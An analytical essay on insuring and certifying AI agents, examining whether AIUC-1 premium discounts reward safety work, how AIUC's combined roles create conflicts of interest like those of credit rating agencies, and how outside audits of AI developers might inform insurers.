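*Why You Should Join*, a newsletter that recommends startups to job seekers, puts the cost of a SOC 2 audit at $20,000 to $60,000 but doesn't give a price for AIUC-1. An AIUC-1 audit may cost more because it includes thousands of simulated attacks, but at a similar price the discount would cover it. If a safety engineer costs $200,000 a year including overheads, the discount would pay for only about four and a half months of their work.

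| Yearly premium | 25% discount | What the discount pays for |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $2,500 | Neither an audit nor an engineer |
| $100,000 | $25,000 | An audit at the cheap end of the range |
| $300,000 | $75,000 | Any audit in the range |
| $1 million | $250,000 | An engineer and a mid-priced audit |

Suppose the bank hires the engineer anyway, and the agent's failure rate halves. Claims fall from ten a year to five, which saves the bank $25,000 if it pays a $5,000 deductible on each. The bank also avoids 495 failures that would not have led to claims. If each would have taken $60 of staff time to fix, that saves about another $30,000. With the 25% discount, the bank gains $130,000 a year, which is less than the engineer costs. If the insurer instead halved the premium, as the pricing formula of Trout and colleagues implies, the gain would be $205,000, just about enough to cover the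 engineer's cost.

Most insurers couldn't afford to halve the premium if much of it covered a failure shared with other customers. In the earlier example of 1,000 policies exposed to one faulty update, only $54,000 of each $300,000 premium covered ordinary claims and expenses. A $75,000 discount for a good test result would cost the insurer more than the result could save it.

One-off fixes are easier to justify than salaries. If the engineer needs two months to build a firm limit on what the agent can transfer, the work costs about $33,000. A $75,000 discount would repay that within six months of renewal, and the limit would still be in place the year after. But the bank has to wait until renewal for the discount, and until then the insurer keeps whatever the fix saves in claims.

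### Advertised and documented discounts

According to Why You Should Join, a promotional newsletter, the audit is a main input to the price of AIUC's insurance, safer systems get better terms, and riskier ones must fix their faults before they can get insurance at all. The newsletter mentions better limits and retentions (the part of a loss that the customer bears) but gives no percentage. Munich Re similarly says that a model's quality and stability determine the premium for aiSure, but it doesn't give a rate.

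These statements describe how the sellers intend to price. A rate schedule filed with a regulator, or quotes for the same agent before and after certification, would be better evidence. The 15–20% surcharge for poor AI documentation, mentioned earlier, has no traceable source.

Other kinds of insurance have firmer figures. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers routinely offer discounts of up to 25% to customers with excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication, software that detects attacks on individual machines, and reliable backups.

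In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff describe the same market very differently. They write that most cyber insurers simply price by revenue and industry, so customers learn that their security hardly affects the premium. Both accounts could be true. If one customer in ten gets the full 25% discount and the others get none, the average discount is 2.5%.

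Changes in market-wide prices can also hide a discount. Cyber insurers raised premiums sharply after a surge of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020. If an insurer raises all its prices by 50%, a customer that has earned a 25% discount still pays 12.5% more than the year before, and could easily but wrongly conclude that its security work achieved nothing.

Nuclear insurers vary their prices more. Trout and colleagues report that premiums differ by up to about 40%, depending on the findings of engineering safety reports. This may be the gap between the best and worst plants, in which case a good plant saves less than 40% compared with an average one. For example, if the average plant paid $1 million, the best might pay $800,000 and the worst $1.33 million.

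Justifying such differences takes a lot of work. American Nuclear Insurers employs its own nuclear engineers, regularly inspects the plants and gives each an Engineering Rating Factor, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a paper by Trout alone. An insurer with a few dozen very large customers can afford this, but not an AI insurer with thousands of $10,000 policies.

The nuclear operators wanted to avoid uninsured losses as well as save on premiums, and both count towards the break-even condition. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they realised how much damage to their own plants they would have to pay for themselves. Trout and colleagues describe how the operators responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which accredits operators' training, sends staff from other plants to carry out inspections, and pools incident data. Serious incidents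 then declined sharply.

### Anaesthesia and the Closed Claims Project

Trout and colleagues also want AI insurers to learn from American hospitals. In the 1970s and early 1980s, most malpractice claims against anaesthetists involved death or permanent brain damage, and premiums were rising. The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) worked with malpractice insurers to set up the Closed Claims Project, which collects confidential records of claims that insurers have closed. Researchers look for patterns in these records and recommend safer practices. *Closed Claims Project Shows Safety Evolution* (Posner, 2001) explains the reasoning that premiums should fall if anaesthesia injured fewer patients.

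Trout and colleagues report that deaths from anaesthesia dropped from 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Over the same period, the share of claims that involved death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%.

They add that insurers rewarded the project's recommended practices with premium reductions of 15–25%. Their source, a survey of state schemes titled *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* (Turpin, 1990), gives a wider range and doesn't mention the Closed Claims Project. Most of the discounts it lists were for following the ASA's monitoring standards or for using pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood, and capnographs, which measure the carbon dioxide in each breath. Together, the two devices can warn an anaesthetist of breathing problems before the patient suffers brain damage.

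| State | Discount | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | 5%, up to $1,000 | Attend a risk-management seminar |
| Massachusetts | 15% or 20% at first, depending on the type of policy | Follow the ASA standards and use both devices where appropriate |
| Alabama | 20% | Use both devices and record their use |
| Louisiana | 20% | Use pulse oximeters, which the insurer had made compulsory |
| Kansas | 25% | Follow the ASA standards |
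| Texas | 6% in 1987, later 25% | Follow the ASA standards |
| Colorado | None | Voluntary guidelines |

In Massachusetts, the discount was part of the saving. The insurer also moved participating anaesthetists into a cheaper risk class, which cut the premium from $24,268 to $20,210 in 1988. The 20% discount then reduced it to about $16,170, a third less than $24,268. This saving may have been more than enough to change an anaesthetist's habits, particularly if the hospital bought the monitors.

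The Massachusetts insurer had received six to eight claims a year for injuries caused by lack of oxygen, but it received only two in total from January 1988 to February 1990. The programme began in mid-1987 and patients often take a year or more to claim, so some of the improvement had probably started earlier.

The insurer St. Paul moved anaesthetists into a cheaper malpractice insurance class in July 1985 because they were already having fewer claims, according to the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's *Anesthesia Claims Decrease*. In Colorado, claims fell without any discount, and the insurer there credited its guidelines. The foundation's president, Ellison Pierce, wrote in *Anesthesiologists’ Malpractice Premiums Declining* that the causes of the decline were "hotly debated". He gave much of the credit to standards and monitors, but also listed better training and greater interest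 in managing risk.

The discounts may have persuaded some anaesthetists to use the monitors, but the Closed Claims Project's main contribution was probably information. Insurers could see from the claims what was killing patients, a device existed that detected it, and they could check fairly easily whether an anaesthetist used one. Insurers of AI systems have few claims to study, and for problems such as false answers nobody has a tool that works as well as a pulse oximeter.

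### Can insurers do the work of regulators?

Scholars have argued for years about whether insurers make their customers safer. Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012) argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurance can replace some government regulation, because insurers are better at collecting the information needed to set safety standards and may also create better incentives. In a shorter version for the Cato Institute, they point out that government regulators aren't paid for performance.

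An insurer has reason to reduce risk even though risk creates demand for its product, because once it has sold a policy, every claim it prevents adds to its profit. Lower losses also let it cut prices and win customers from its rivals. In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, Baker and Swedloff count seven ways in which liability insurers act like regulators. Besides pricing, these include choosing customers, writing conditions into contracts, giving safety advice and paying for research. A small discount therefore doesn't prove that an insurer has little influence over safety.

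Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz are sceptical of the idea that insurers reduce harm, which they call the "regulation thesis". They object partly to what gets counted as a reduction. The vendor in the earlier example spends $30,000 a year checking its agent's riskier actions. Once insured, it would be tempted to stop, and stopping would add $100,000 to its expected losses. If the insurer makes it keep the checks, expected losses stay where they were before it bought insurance. This is useful because it prevents damage that the policy would otherwise have caused, but it makes the public no safer than before.

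Insurers can also cut their costs without preventing any harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* cites research finding that employment insurers mostly coached companies on avoiding lawsuits and did less to improve how those companies treated their staff. In cyber insurance, lawyers hired after a breach have kept damaging findings hidden. An AI insurer could similarly save money by advising customers to keep fewer logs, which would make accidents harder to investigate and learn from.

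Schwarcz and Wolff think AI insurance will develop the way cyber insurance did. In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss expanding the cyber insurance market, hoping that insurers would learn which security measures worked and give discounts for them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to strengthen security. Insurers lacked good data, attackers kept changing their methods, and insurers could learn from a questionnaire that a company encrypted its data but not whether it had done so properly. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI systems to be at least as hard to assess, and want governments to require audits and incident reports instead of waiting for insurers.

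This is probably too harsh on cyber insurers. Tech Policy Press credits their caution with helping to make multi-factor authentication standard. If so, insurers did spread at least one useful precaution, though largely by requiring it for coverage rather than by offering discounts.

#### Why insurers compete by asking less

Insurers find it hardest to demand precautions in a soft market, when competition for customers is strong and prices are falling. Suppose one insurer charges the bank $300,000 but gives 25% off if the bank's agent passes a $40,000 test. The bank would pay $265,000 in total, including the test. A rival offers the same cover for $255,000 without requiring a test. The bank saves $10,000 by choosing the rival and leaving the agent untested.

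The rival insurer may be charging too little, but it could take two years of claims to find out. It may also be willing to undercharge, since *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* notes that insurers sometimes underprice a new kind of cover to gain customers and collect claims data sooner.

Trout and colleagues accept that this happened in cyber insurance. They argue that if reinsurers and oversight bodies had pressed for minimum requirements earlier, multi-factor authentication would have spread sooner and might have limited the surge in ransomware. They want reinsurers to press for minimum requirements in AI insurance too, for example by insisting that customers limit which tools and data an agent can use. A carrier that depends on reinsurance couldn't then win business by dropping the requirement. AIUC would benefit if reinsurers chose AIUC-1 as the minimum, but the argument applies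 to any decent standard.

#### AIUC's reply to the sceptics

The fullest reply to the sceptics is Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* Trout works for AIUC, which did not fund the paper. He accepts many of the sceptics' examples and tries to explain when insurers succeed.

Studies of insurance for frequent, minor pollution find that it sometimes makes companies more careless, and at best helps a little. For catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, insurance appears to reduce harm. Trout's explanation is that an insurer can wait for claims data when losses are small, but makes more effort beforehand when a single catastrophe could ruin it. People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get disproportionate attention.

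The type of insurer matters too. Most of the successes involve mutuals, which their customers own, and even the sceptics agree that specialist insurers can be effective. The anaesthesia discounts fit this pattern. Doctors owned the Kansas insurer, the insurers in Alabama, Louisiana and Oregon were mutuals, and the state controlled the one in Massachusetts.

Trout also cites some evidence on ordinary customers, from a US study of drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30% safer. Monitoring an AI agent's actions might have a similar effect if its owner can act on the data.

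Trout's reply supports insuring the companies that develop the most powerful models much more than it supports the policies AIUC sells today. Trout finds that insurers have far less potential to reduce small risks and product accidents, partly because customers already punish companies whose products fail. For the model developers, Trout recommends compulsory insurance through a single specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, and doubts that one would form without government intervention. AIUC, by contrast, is a startup selling policies for refund agents in a competitive market.

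### Harm that a discount cannot reward

An insurer saves money only on losses it would have paid. Suppose an AI company has a $10 million insurance limit and $5 million of its own assets, and its agent has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 million of harm. A precaution that halves that chance would prevent $25,000 of expected harm a year.

| Who bears the loss | Share of the $50 million | Yearly benefit from the precaution |
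|---|---|---|
| The insurer | $10 million | $5,000 |
| The company | $5 million | $2,500 |
| The victims | $35 million | $17,500 |

Even if an insurer passed on its whole saving, the premium would fall by only $5,000. If the precaution cost $15,000, it would be well worth having, but the company would lose $7,500 a year by paying for it. An article in Noema similarly argues that once harm is large enough to exhaust the insurance and bankrupt the company, the company has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm gets. It proposes punitive damages as a remedy.

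A discount also can't reward a company for preventing harm that nobody can sue over. An agent that steers 100,000 people towards a slightly worse phone contract might cost them $20 each, or $2 million altogether. Few of them would notice and fewer would sue, so liability insurers would pay almost nothing and have no reason to charge less for a fairer agent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which comments on a draft California report on AI policy, warns that insurance "likely will not work without liability". It criticises the California draft for suggesting that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others.

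Exclusions also limit how much safety work saves an insurer. If a policy excludes false answers caused by the foundation model, a vendor that adds a filter to catch them saves its insurer nothing. The vendor may still want the filter because it bears those losses. But if its contracts pass the losses on to customers, neither the vendor nor its insurer gains much from preventing them.

Some safety work also helps other companies. A vendor that finds and reports a weakness in a widely used model protects everyone who uses that model, but the vendor's insurer saves on only one policy. An insurer that covers many of those companies would gain more, which Trout and colleagues see as a reason for insurers to pay for shared safety research. They compare such work to a fire-resistant roof, which also protects the neighbours.

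### Cover, limits and contracts

Passing a test may matter more for whether a company can get insurance than for what it pays. CSIS argues that for many American businesses, an activity they can't insure is in effect prohibited. A hospital or bank may refuse to let its staff use an AI agent without cover. If the agent would earn the bank $500,000 a year, a certificate that makes the agent insurable is worth far more than $75,000 off the premium. Louisiana's malpractice insurer used both incentives, giving a 20% discount for pulse oximeters and also making them compulsory.

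An insurer's threat to refuse coverage works only if other insurers would refuse too, and it gives a company no reason to do better than the minimum.

Higher coverage limits are another possible reward. Suppose a vendor's insurer offers $1 million of cover for an untested agent and $5 million for a certified one, and a large customer insists on $5 million. If the contract brings in $800,000 a year at a 25% profit, the higher limit is worth $200,000 a year to the vendor, enough to pay for the engineer. A slight drawback is that a company with more cover has less of its own money at stake.

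Companies seem to want AI insurance. Trout and colleagues report that in the Geneva Association's survey of insurance buyers, more than 90% saw a need for cover tailored to generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. People often don't buy things they say they would pay for, so actual demand may be lower. The savings from a discount may also be small. If a company that spends $100,000 a year on insurance paid 10% more for AI cover, the cover would add $10,000, and a 25% discount on that amount would save $2,500. That company would have little reason to commission a $20,000 audit just for the discount.

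A vendor might pay for an audit to win a customer. *Why You Should Join* cites figures that 29% of vendors have lost a deal because they lacked a compliance certificate and that 72% have undergone an audit specifically to win a client, though these figures seem to cover compliance in general, not AI specifically. At a 20% profit margin, a vendor that spends $60,000 on an audit needs $300,000 of extra sales to recover the cost, which a single large contract could provide. The vendor would need a premium of $240,000 to recover the cost from a 25% discount alone.

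Certification helps a vendor win sales more reliably than safety does. A buyer that asks only whether a vendor is certified will treat an agent that barely passed the same as one that passed easily, so the vendor has no commercial reason to pay for more safety work than it needs to pass. It may also choose whichever standard is cheapest to meet. Once all its competitors are certified, certification no longer wins it business, but it has to keep paying for audits to avoid losing customers.

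## When one firm writes the standard, tests and underwrites

Vendors often buy a certificate to win customers, but those customers learn little from it unless the issuer is willing to turn vendors down. AIUC writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and arranges the insurance. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, calls this chain of incentives the most consequential issue with the certification. He also reports security researcher Zack Korman's argument that it creates a conflict of interest at every step.

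### Who does the work and who pays

| Step | Who does it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Write the standard | AIUC, with advice from companies' security leaders | Nobody directly, as the standard is public |
| Find and fix gaps | The vendor, with AIUC's help | The vendor |
| Run the technical tests | AIUC | The vendor |
| Audit policies and other evidence | Schellman or another firm that AIUC accredits | The vendor, which chooses the auditor |
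| Issue the certificate | AIUC | The vendor |
| Design and price the insurance | AIUC, with the carriers | The carriers, out of premiums |
| Pay claims | The carriers | The carriers |

Rune Kvist agreed in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, that certification costs five or six figures, depending on the product. The host, Nathan Labenz, is an investor in AIUC. A six-figure price would exceed the $75,000 that the bank in the earlier example would save with a 25% discount.

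AIUC doesn't appear to bear any share of the claims. Its co-founder Rajiv Dattani said in the same interview that it would become an MGA without a balance sheet. The carriers would pay it according to their profit on the policies, so large losses would reduce or eliminate its pay. The newsletter Why You Should Join describes a different arrangement, in which AIUC earns a commission on premiums and perhaps an extra commission for meeting loss ratio and sales volume targets. Dattani was describing a plan and the newsletter gives no source, so the actual terms are uncertain.

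The carriers' identities are also unclear. *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), by Mindgard, which sells AI security testing, names Beazley as one but cites only unnamed media reports.

### The case for combining the roles

An ordinary auditor keeps its fee even if the client has an accident the following month. Kvist argues that AIUC has more reason to be honest, because if certified agents caused large losses, carriers would stop working with it and it would go out of business.

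Claims can also improve the standard. Suppose several certified agents send refunds to thieves who have just changed the email address on a passenger's account. AIUC could add this trick to its next quarterly tests, and vendors whose agents failed would have to fix them. If three separate firms handled the claims, the tests and the standard, the carrier would have to share confidential claims with the tester, and the tester would have to persuade the firm that writes the standard to update it.

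Dattani adds that insurers don't want requirements to be too strict either, because customers would go without insurance if the requirements were burdensome or had little to do with risk.

Combining the roles may also help the market start. Insurers want test results before they offer good terms, but vendors don't want to pay for tests until insurers reward testing. Trout and colleagues call this a cold-start problem and think the industry has to coordinate to solve it. A firm that supplies both the tests and the insurance can start on its own. Kvist expects AIUC to lose money at first while it gathers data, according to TBPN Digest.

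### What AIUC could earn from a weak agent

How well these incentives keep AIUC honest depends on how much it loses by certifying an agent it should have rejected. Suppose AIUC charges $50,000 for a certification, which costs it $30,000 to carry out, and the vendor then buys a policy for $100,000. The carrier has $15,000 of expenses besides what it pays AIUC, and it expects claims of $50,000 a year from a sound agent and $110,000 from a weak one. Before paying AIUC, it therefore makes $35,000 on the sound agent and loses $25,000 on the weak one. The table shows what AIUC would gain by certifying each.

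| How the carrier pays AIUC | Sound agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of the premium | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Half of the combined profit on all its policies | $37,500 | $7,500 |
| Nothing, because the vendor buys no insurance | $20,000 | $20,000 |

If AIUC earned a commission on premiums, it would make as much from the weak agent as from the sound one. If it took a share of the profit instead, the weak agent would be much less attractive, but AIUC would still gain $7,500 by passing it, because the certification fee exceeds the lost profit. AIUC would lose $105,000 by passing the weak agent if all the insurance figures were ten times as large. It therefore has the strongest incentive to be strict with customers that buy a lot of insurance.

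AIUC can ask the vendor to fix a weak agent and then test it again, so it would rarely have to choose between passing the agent and losing the customer. It would instead be tempted to stop testing one round too early. Kvist said in the interview that deciding when to stop is a judgement call that depends on how much assurance the market will pay for.

The last row of the table may describe many vendors. Dattani thinks almost every valuable use of AI needs outside testing, but some low-risk uses don't need insurance. When AIUC certifies an agent without insuring it, a bad certification decision can damage AIUC's reputation but can't lead to a claim on one of its policies.

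A profit share also does little to discourage AIUC from accepting the risk of rare, very large losses. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance each year of causing a $5 million loss. In 99 years out of 100, AIUC collects its usual pay. In the other year, the carrier pays $5 million, while AIUC loses at most what it would have earned, unless the carrier also stops working with it.

Carriers might take a long time to notice that AIUC had become lenient. On the figures above, if they insured 100 sound agents and five weak ones, their expected loss ratio would be about 53% instead of 50%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 50 weak agents it would be 70%, and they would probably investigate. But by the time those claims arrived, AIUC might have been passing weak agents for two years.

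### Tests, repairs and rival insurers

AIUC decides how often its standard requires tests and also sells those tests, so it could profit from an extra round of testing that cost vendors more than it saved in claims. Many of the security leaders who advise AIUC work for companies that buy AI agents, so they have good reason to object to a weak standard but less reason to object to an expensive one. Vendors also contribute, and they have the opposite interest.

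AIUC also helps fix the agents it tests. According to Schellman's *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), AIUC's team works with the vendor to close gaps before running the technical tests. Insurers often advise customers on preventing losses, and this help may do more for safety than the certificate does. But if AIUC tells a vendor to install a particular filter, it later has to judge its own advice. Schellman says it works only as an assessor, not a consultant, but AIUC runs the technical tests.

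Rival insurers could accept AIUC-1 certificates too, but AIUC would know more about the applicants. Suppose half of the certified vendors passed easily and have expected losses of $50,000 a year, while the other half needed four rounds of repairs and have expected losses of $110,000. AIUC can see the difference and advise its carriers to charge the two groups different premiums. A rival that sees only the certificates would charge everyone $80,000 (leaving expenses aside), attract only the riskier vendors and lose $30,000 a year on each. It could ask applicants for their full test reports, but it would also need the results from before the repairs to avoid this problem.

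### Credit ratings before 2008

Zeltser compares AIUC with the credit rating agencies, which estimate how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The agencies charged investors for ratings until around 1970, when they began charging the borrowers whose bonds they rated. Bush's *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies* explains that many investors had been using ratings without paying for them, and that the change also let agencies assess information that wasn't public. AIUC has similar reasons to charge vendors. A company that paid to have an agent tested could pass the results to others, and the tester needs the vendor's cooperation to see its code and logs.

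Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later failed. *Ratings Reform* (2011) attributes part of the crisis to inflated ratings and argues that the agencies had too little incentive to be accurate, because they had few competitors, faced almost no legal liability and took their fees from issuers. According to WatersTechnology's *'Issuer-Pays' Rating Model Draws Fire*, Jerome Fons, a former managing director at Moody's, also blamed rating shopping, in which issuers could show a proposed security to several agencies before deciding which to hire.

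One advantage of combining the roles is that a vendor can't shop around for an AIUC-1 technical test, since AIUC runs them all. The vendor can still shop around for an auditor or an easier standard. Suppose each auditor has a 20% chance of accepting a vendor's inadequate safety procedures. If the vendor can approach three auditors who judge independently, it has about a 49% chance of finding one that accepts the procedures. AIUC reviews the audit reports, which should reduce this chance.

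Issuers' fees may not have been the main cause of the inflated ratings. stories.finance's *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* examines the two years from July 2007, when issuers sold almost no new securities backed by subprime mortgages, so S&P had no such fees to win. Its ratings of existing securities still remained too high compared with market prices and other analysts' views, possibly because S&P didn't want to admit earlier mistakes. AIUC could be similarly reluctant to admit a mistake if a quarterly test showed that it should never have certified an agent.

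The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends charging issuers for ratings. It found that securities with higher ratings defaulted less often over ten years, even in the mortgage markets at the centre of the crisis. But ratings can rank securities correctly and still be too generous. If 10% of the top group and 30% of the next default, the ranking is correct, but an investor who expected almost no defaults in the top group would lose a lot of money. Insurers could correct for overly generous certificates by adjusting their prices once they had enough claims, but a company that relies on a certificate to choose an agent would find this harder.

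Kvist responds to the comparison by saying that Moody's had only trust at stake, whereas AIUC has its insurance business at stake. This difference is real if AIUC's pay depends heavily on claims and the certified agent is insured. Otherwise, AIUC's position is much like Moody's.

Similar complaints have returned in private credit (lending by investment funds and other non-banks). Segram (2026) reports that the chair of the bank UBS accused insurers of "ratings arbitrage" in that market. People who use ratings don't always want them to be strict. A bank manager eager to launch an AI agent might also prefer a certificate that is easy to get.

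### Independence rules for auditors and certifiers

Financial auditors are also paid by the companies they examine, but rules limit the conflict of interest. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires auditors to be independent in fact and in appearance, as Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants* explains. It restricts their financial, employment and business relationships with clients, and the other services they can sell to those clients. The US Government Accountability Office has similar standards for government audits, and lists some services that impair an auditor's independence whatever precautions the auditor takes.

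ISO/IEC 17065, the international standard for firms that certify products, bars them from designing the products they certify or offering consultancy to their clients. It also requires someone who didn't carry out the evaluation to make the final decision. iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) describes a newer standard for firms that certify companies against ISO 42001, which includes rules on impartiality and conflicts of interest. Individual schemes can be more specific. Auditors for CyberSecure Canada, a cybersecurity certification, must not have helped the client prepare in the previous two years, according to the consultancy Maple GRC.

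To meet ISO/IEC 17065, AIUC would probably have to stop helping vendors with repairs. It could leave that work to other firms and have staff who took no part in the tests decide who gets a certificate.

The insurance is harder to judge by these rules. It gives AIUC a financial interest in its clients, which auditors normally have to avoid, but that interest is also AIUC's main reason to be strict. After an accident, AIUC's interest can conflict with the client's. In the earlier example, an insurer disputed a claim because the airline's test, due in June, took place in late July. AIUC might have caused that delay, and it would have to say whether the certificate was still valid. If it shared the profit, it would also earn more if the insurer refused to pay. The policy should let somebody else decide whether the certificate was valid.

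No outside body appears to accredit AIUC as a certifier, though AIUC checks the auditors it accredits. Sensiba, for example, held only provisional accreditation during a witness audit, in which the accrediting body observes the auditor at work. Several of these auditors are also accredited by national bodies, but that accreditation may not cover AIUC-1. The accreditation Schellman (2026) mentions when announcing its AIUC-1 work is for ISO 42001.

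### Other firms that assess and insure

Munich Re has a simpler incentive to be accurate, because it bears the loss if it overrates a model and insures the model's performance. The customer may still disagree with the assessment, but Munich Re gains nothing by being too generous unless it is willing to lose money to win business.

Armilla resembles AIUC more closely, since it both evaluates systems and sells policies while Lloyd's underwriters bear the losses. AgentInsured sees this as a strength of the coverholder arrangement, because it lets a specialist in AI testing do the underwriting. But the Lloyd's underwriters need to know whether Armilla's pay depends on premiums or profit. The risk of leniency would be greater if vendors also used Armilla's evaluations to win customers, because they might pay for a favourable result even if they didn't want insurance.

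The startup Mount combines even more of the work. Its backer, the accelerator Y Combinator, says it tests AI systems, helps to fix them and insures the remaining risk. Customers and carriers should ask it the same questions about repairs and pay. Ross reported that Testudo prices policies from high-level facts about the customer. This makes it less exposed to these conflicts, such as the temptation to pass a weak agent in a test, but it also means Testudo knows less about the agent.

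### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to have separate firms run the technical tests. AIUC already uses outside auditors for policies and other evidence, but an underwriter learns more about likely losses from the tests. Competing testers would need close supervision to keep vendors from choosing the most lenient one. The blueprint by Trout and colleagues also separates some of the roles, assigning standards and the accreditation of auditors to advisory bodies rather than to carriers or MGAs. Its lead author, however, works for a firm that sets standards and accredits auditors while also arranging insurance.

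AIUC could publish its methods and failure rates much sooner. If 198 of 200 applicants eventually earn a certificate, the tests may be too easy, or AIUC may be good at getting vendors to fix their agents. First-round results would help show which. AIUC should also explain what happens when a certified agent fails a quarterly test, since Mindgard found no published procedure. It could publish its attacks only after retiring them, so that vendors don't train their agents to resist only the attacks in use.

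Publishing data doesn't guarantee anybody will use it. After the financial crisis, US regulators required issuers to share data with rating agencies they hadn't hired, so that those agencies could offer second opinions. GlobalCapital's *Dealers should pay for credit ratings* calls the rule a "damp squib", because the agencies had little interest in working for free. A similar rule might work better for AI insurance, since a rival insurer could use AIUC's test data to win profitable customers.

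Carriers could also make AIUC bear part of each loss. If it paid 10% of claims in the earlier example, the weak agent would cost it $11,000 a year and the sound one $5,000. That $6,000 difference is small compared with the $20,000 AIUC makes on the certificate. A larger share would be more effective, but one faulty model update could then bankrupt a startup. Withholding part of AIUC's certification fee until a year or two has passed without large claims might work better, though this would do nothing about certified agents that nobody insures.

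Insurers can reduce their dependence on AIUC by accepting other standards and tests. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that financial institutions should be free to use any suitable framework, and disclosed its commercial interest. It also warned that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can cause "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests missed an attack, all the agents it had certified might be vulnerable, including every agent covered by an insurer that accepted only AIUC-1.

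Accreditation would let an outside body check whether AIUC follows its own rules. CSIS goes further and calls for government licensing of independent verification organisations and for standards that insurers can use. But an accreditor mostly checks a certifier's procedures, so a properly run certification might still be only weakly related to losses.

Only insurance claims can show whether certified agents cause fewer losses than uncertified ones. The shared incident database that Trout and colleagues propose would let someone other than AIUC make that comparison. AIUC would give up some of its advantage over rivals by contributing its data, but Trout and colleagues expect such advantages to erode quickly anyway.

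Publishing first-round failure rates and getting outside accreditation seem the easiest of these remedies to justify now, because neither requires AIUC to give up its insurance business or wait years for claims data.

### The growth of outside auditing

Schellman became the first AIUC-1 auditor in February 2026. Sensiba has since listed Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as auditors too, and BSI audits operational controls for the certification. In Britain, hundreds of firms sell some form of AI assurance. BSI warns that many of them also develop AI, which raises doubts about their independence.

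Interest in auditing the companies that develop the most powerful models is also growing. AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of these companies. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* lists four AVERI affiliates among its co-authors, including Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, though co-authors don't necessarily endorse all of its recommendations on auditing.

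In December 2026, the US companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. All six attended the meeting described in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that each company must also form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. The companies had promised both steps in a voluntary accord with President Trump in September, but without dates.

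The commitment is weak in some ways. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) describes the accord as nonbinding, and Faisal reports no penalty for missing a deadline. The companies will hire the auditors themselves, which creates the same conflict of interest as issuer-paid credit ratings. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, so the auditors may start work before the companies have agreed on the standards to check.

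These audits could still help insurers judge the risk that one faulty update causes losses for many policyholders at once. An auditor could check whether a developer releases updates in stages and can quickly reverse them. Insurers would need to see the findings, and a developer may not want to share them. Before agreeing to a large policy for a developer, a carrier could require the audit report and ask what other work the auditor does for that developer.
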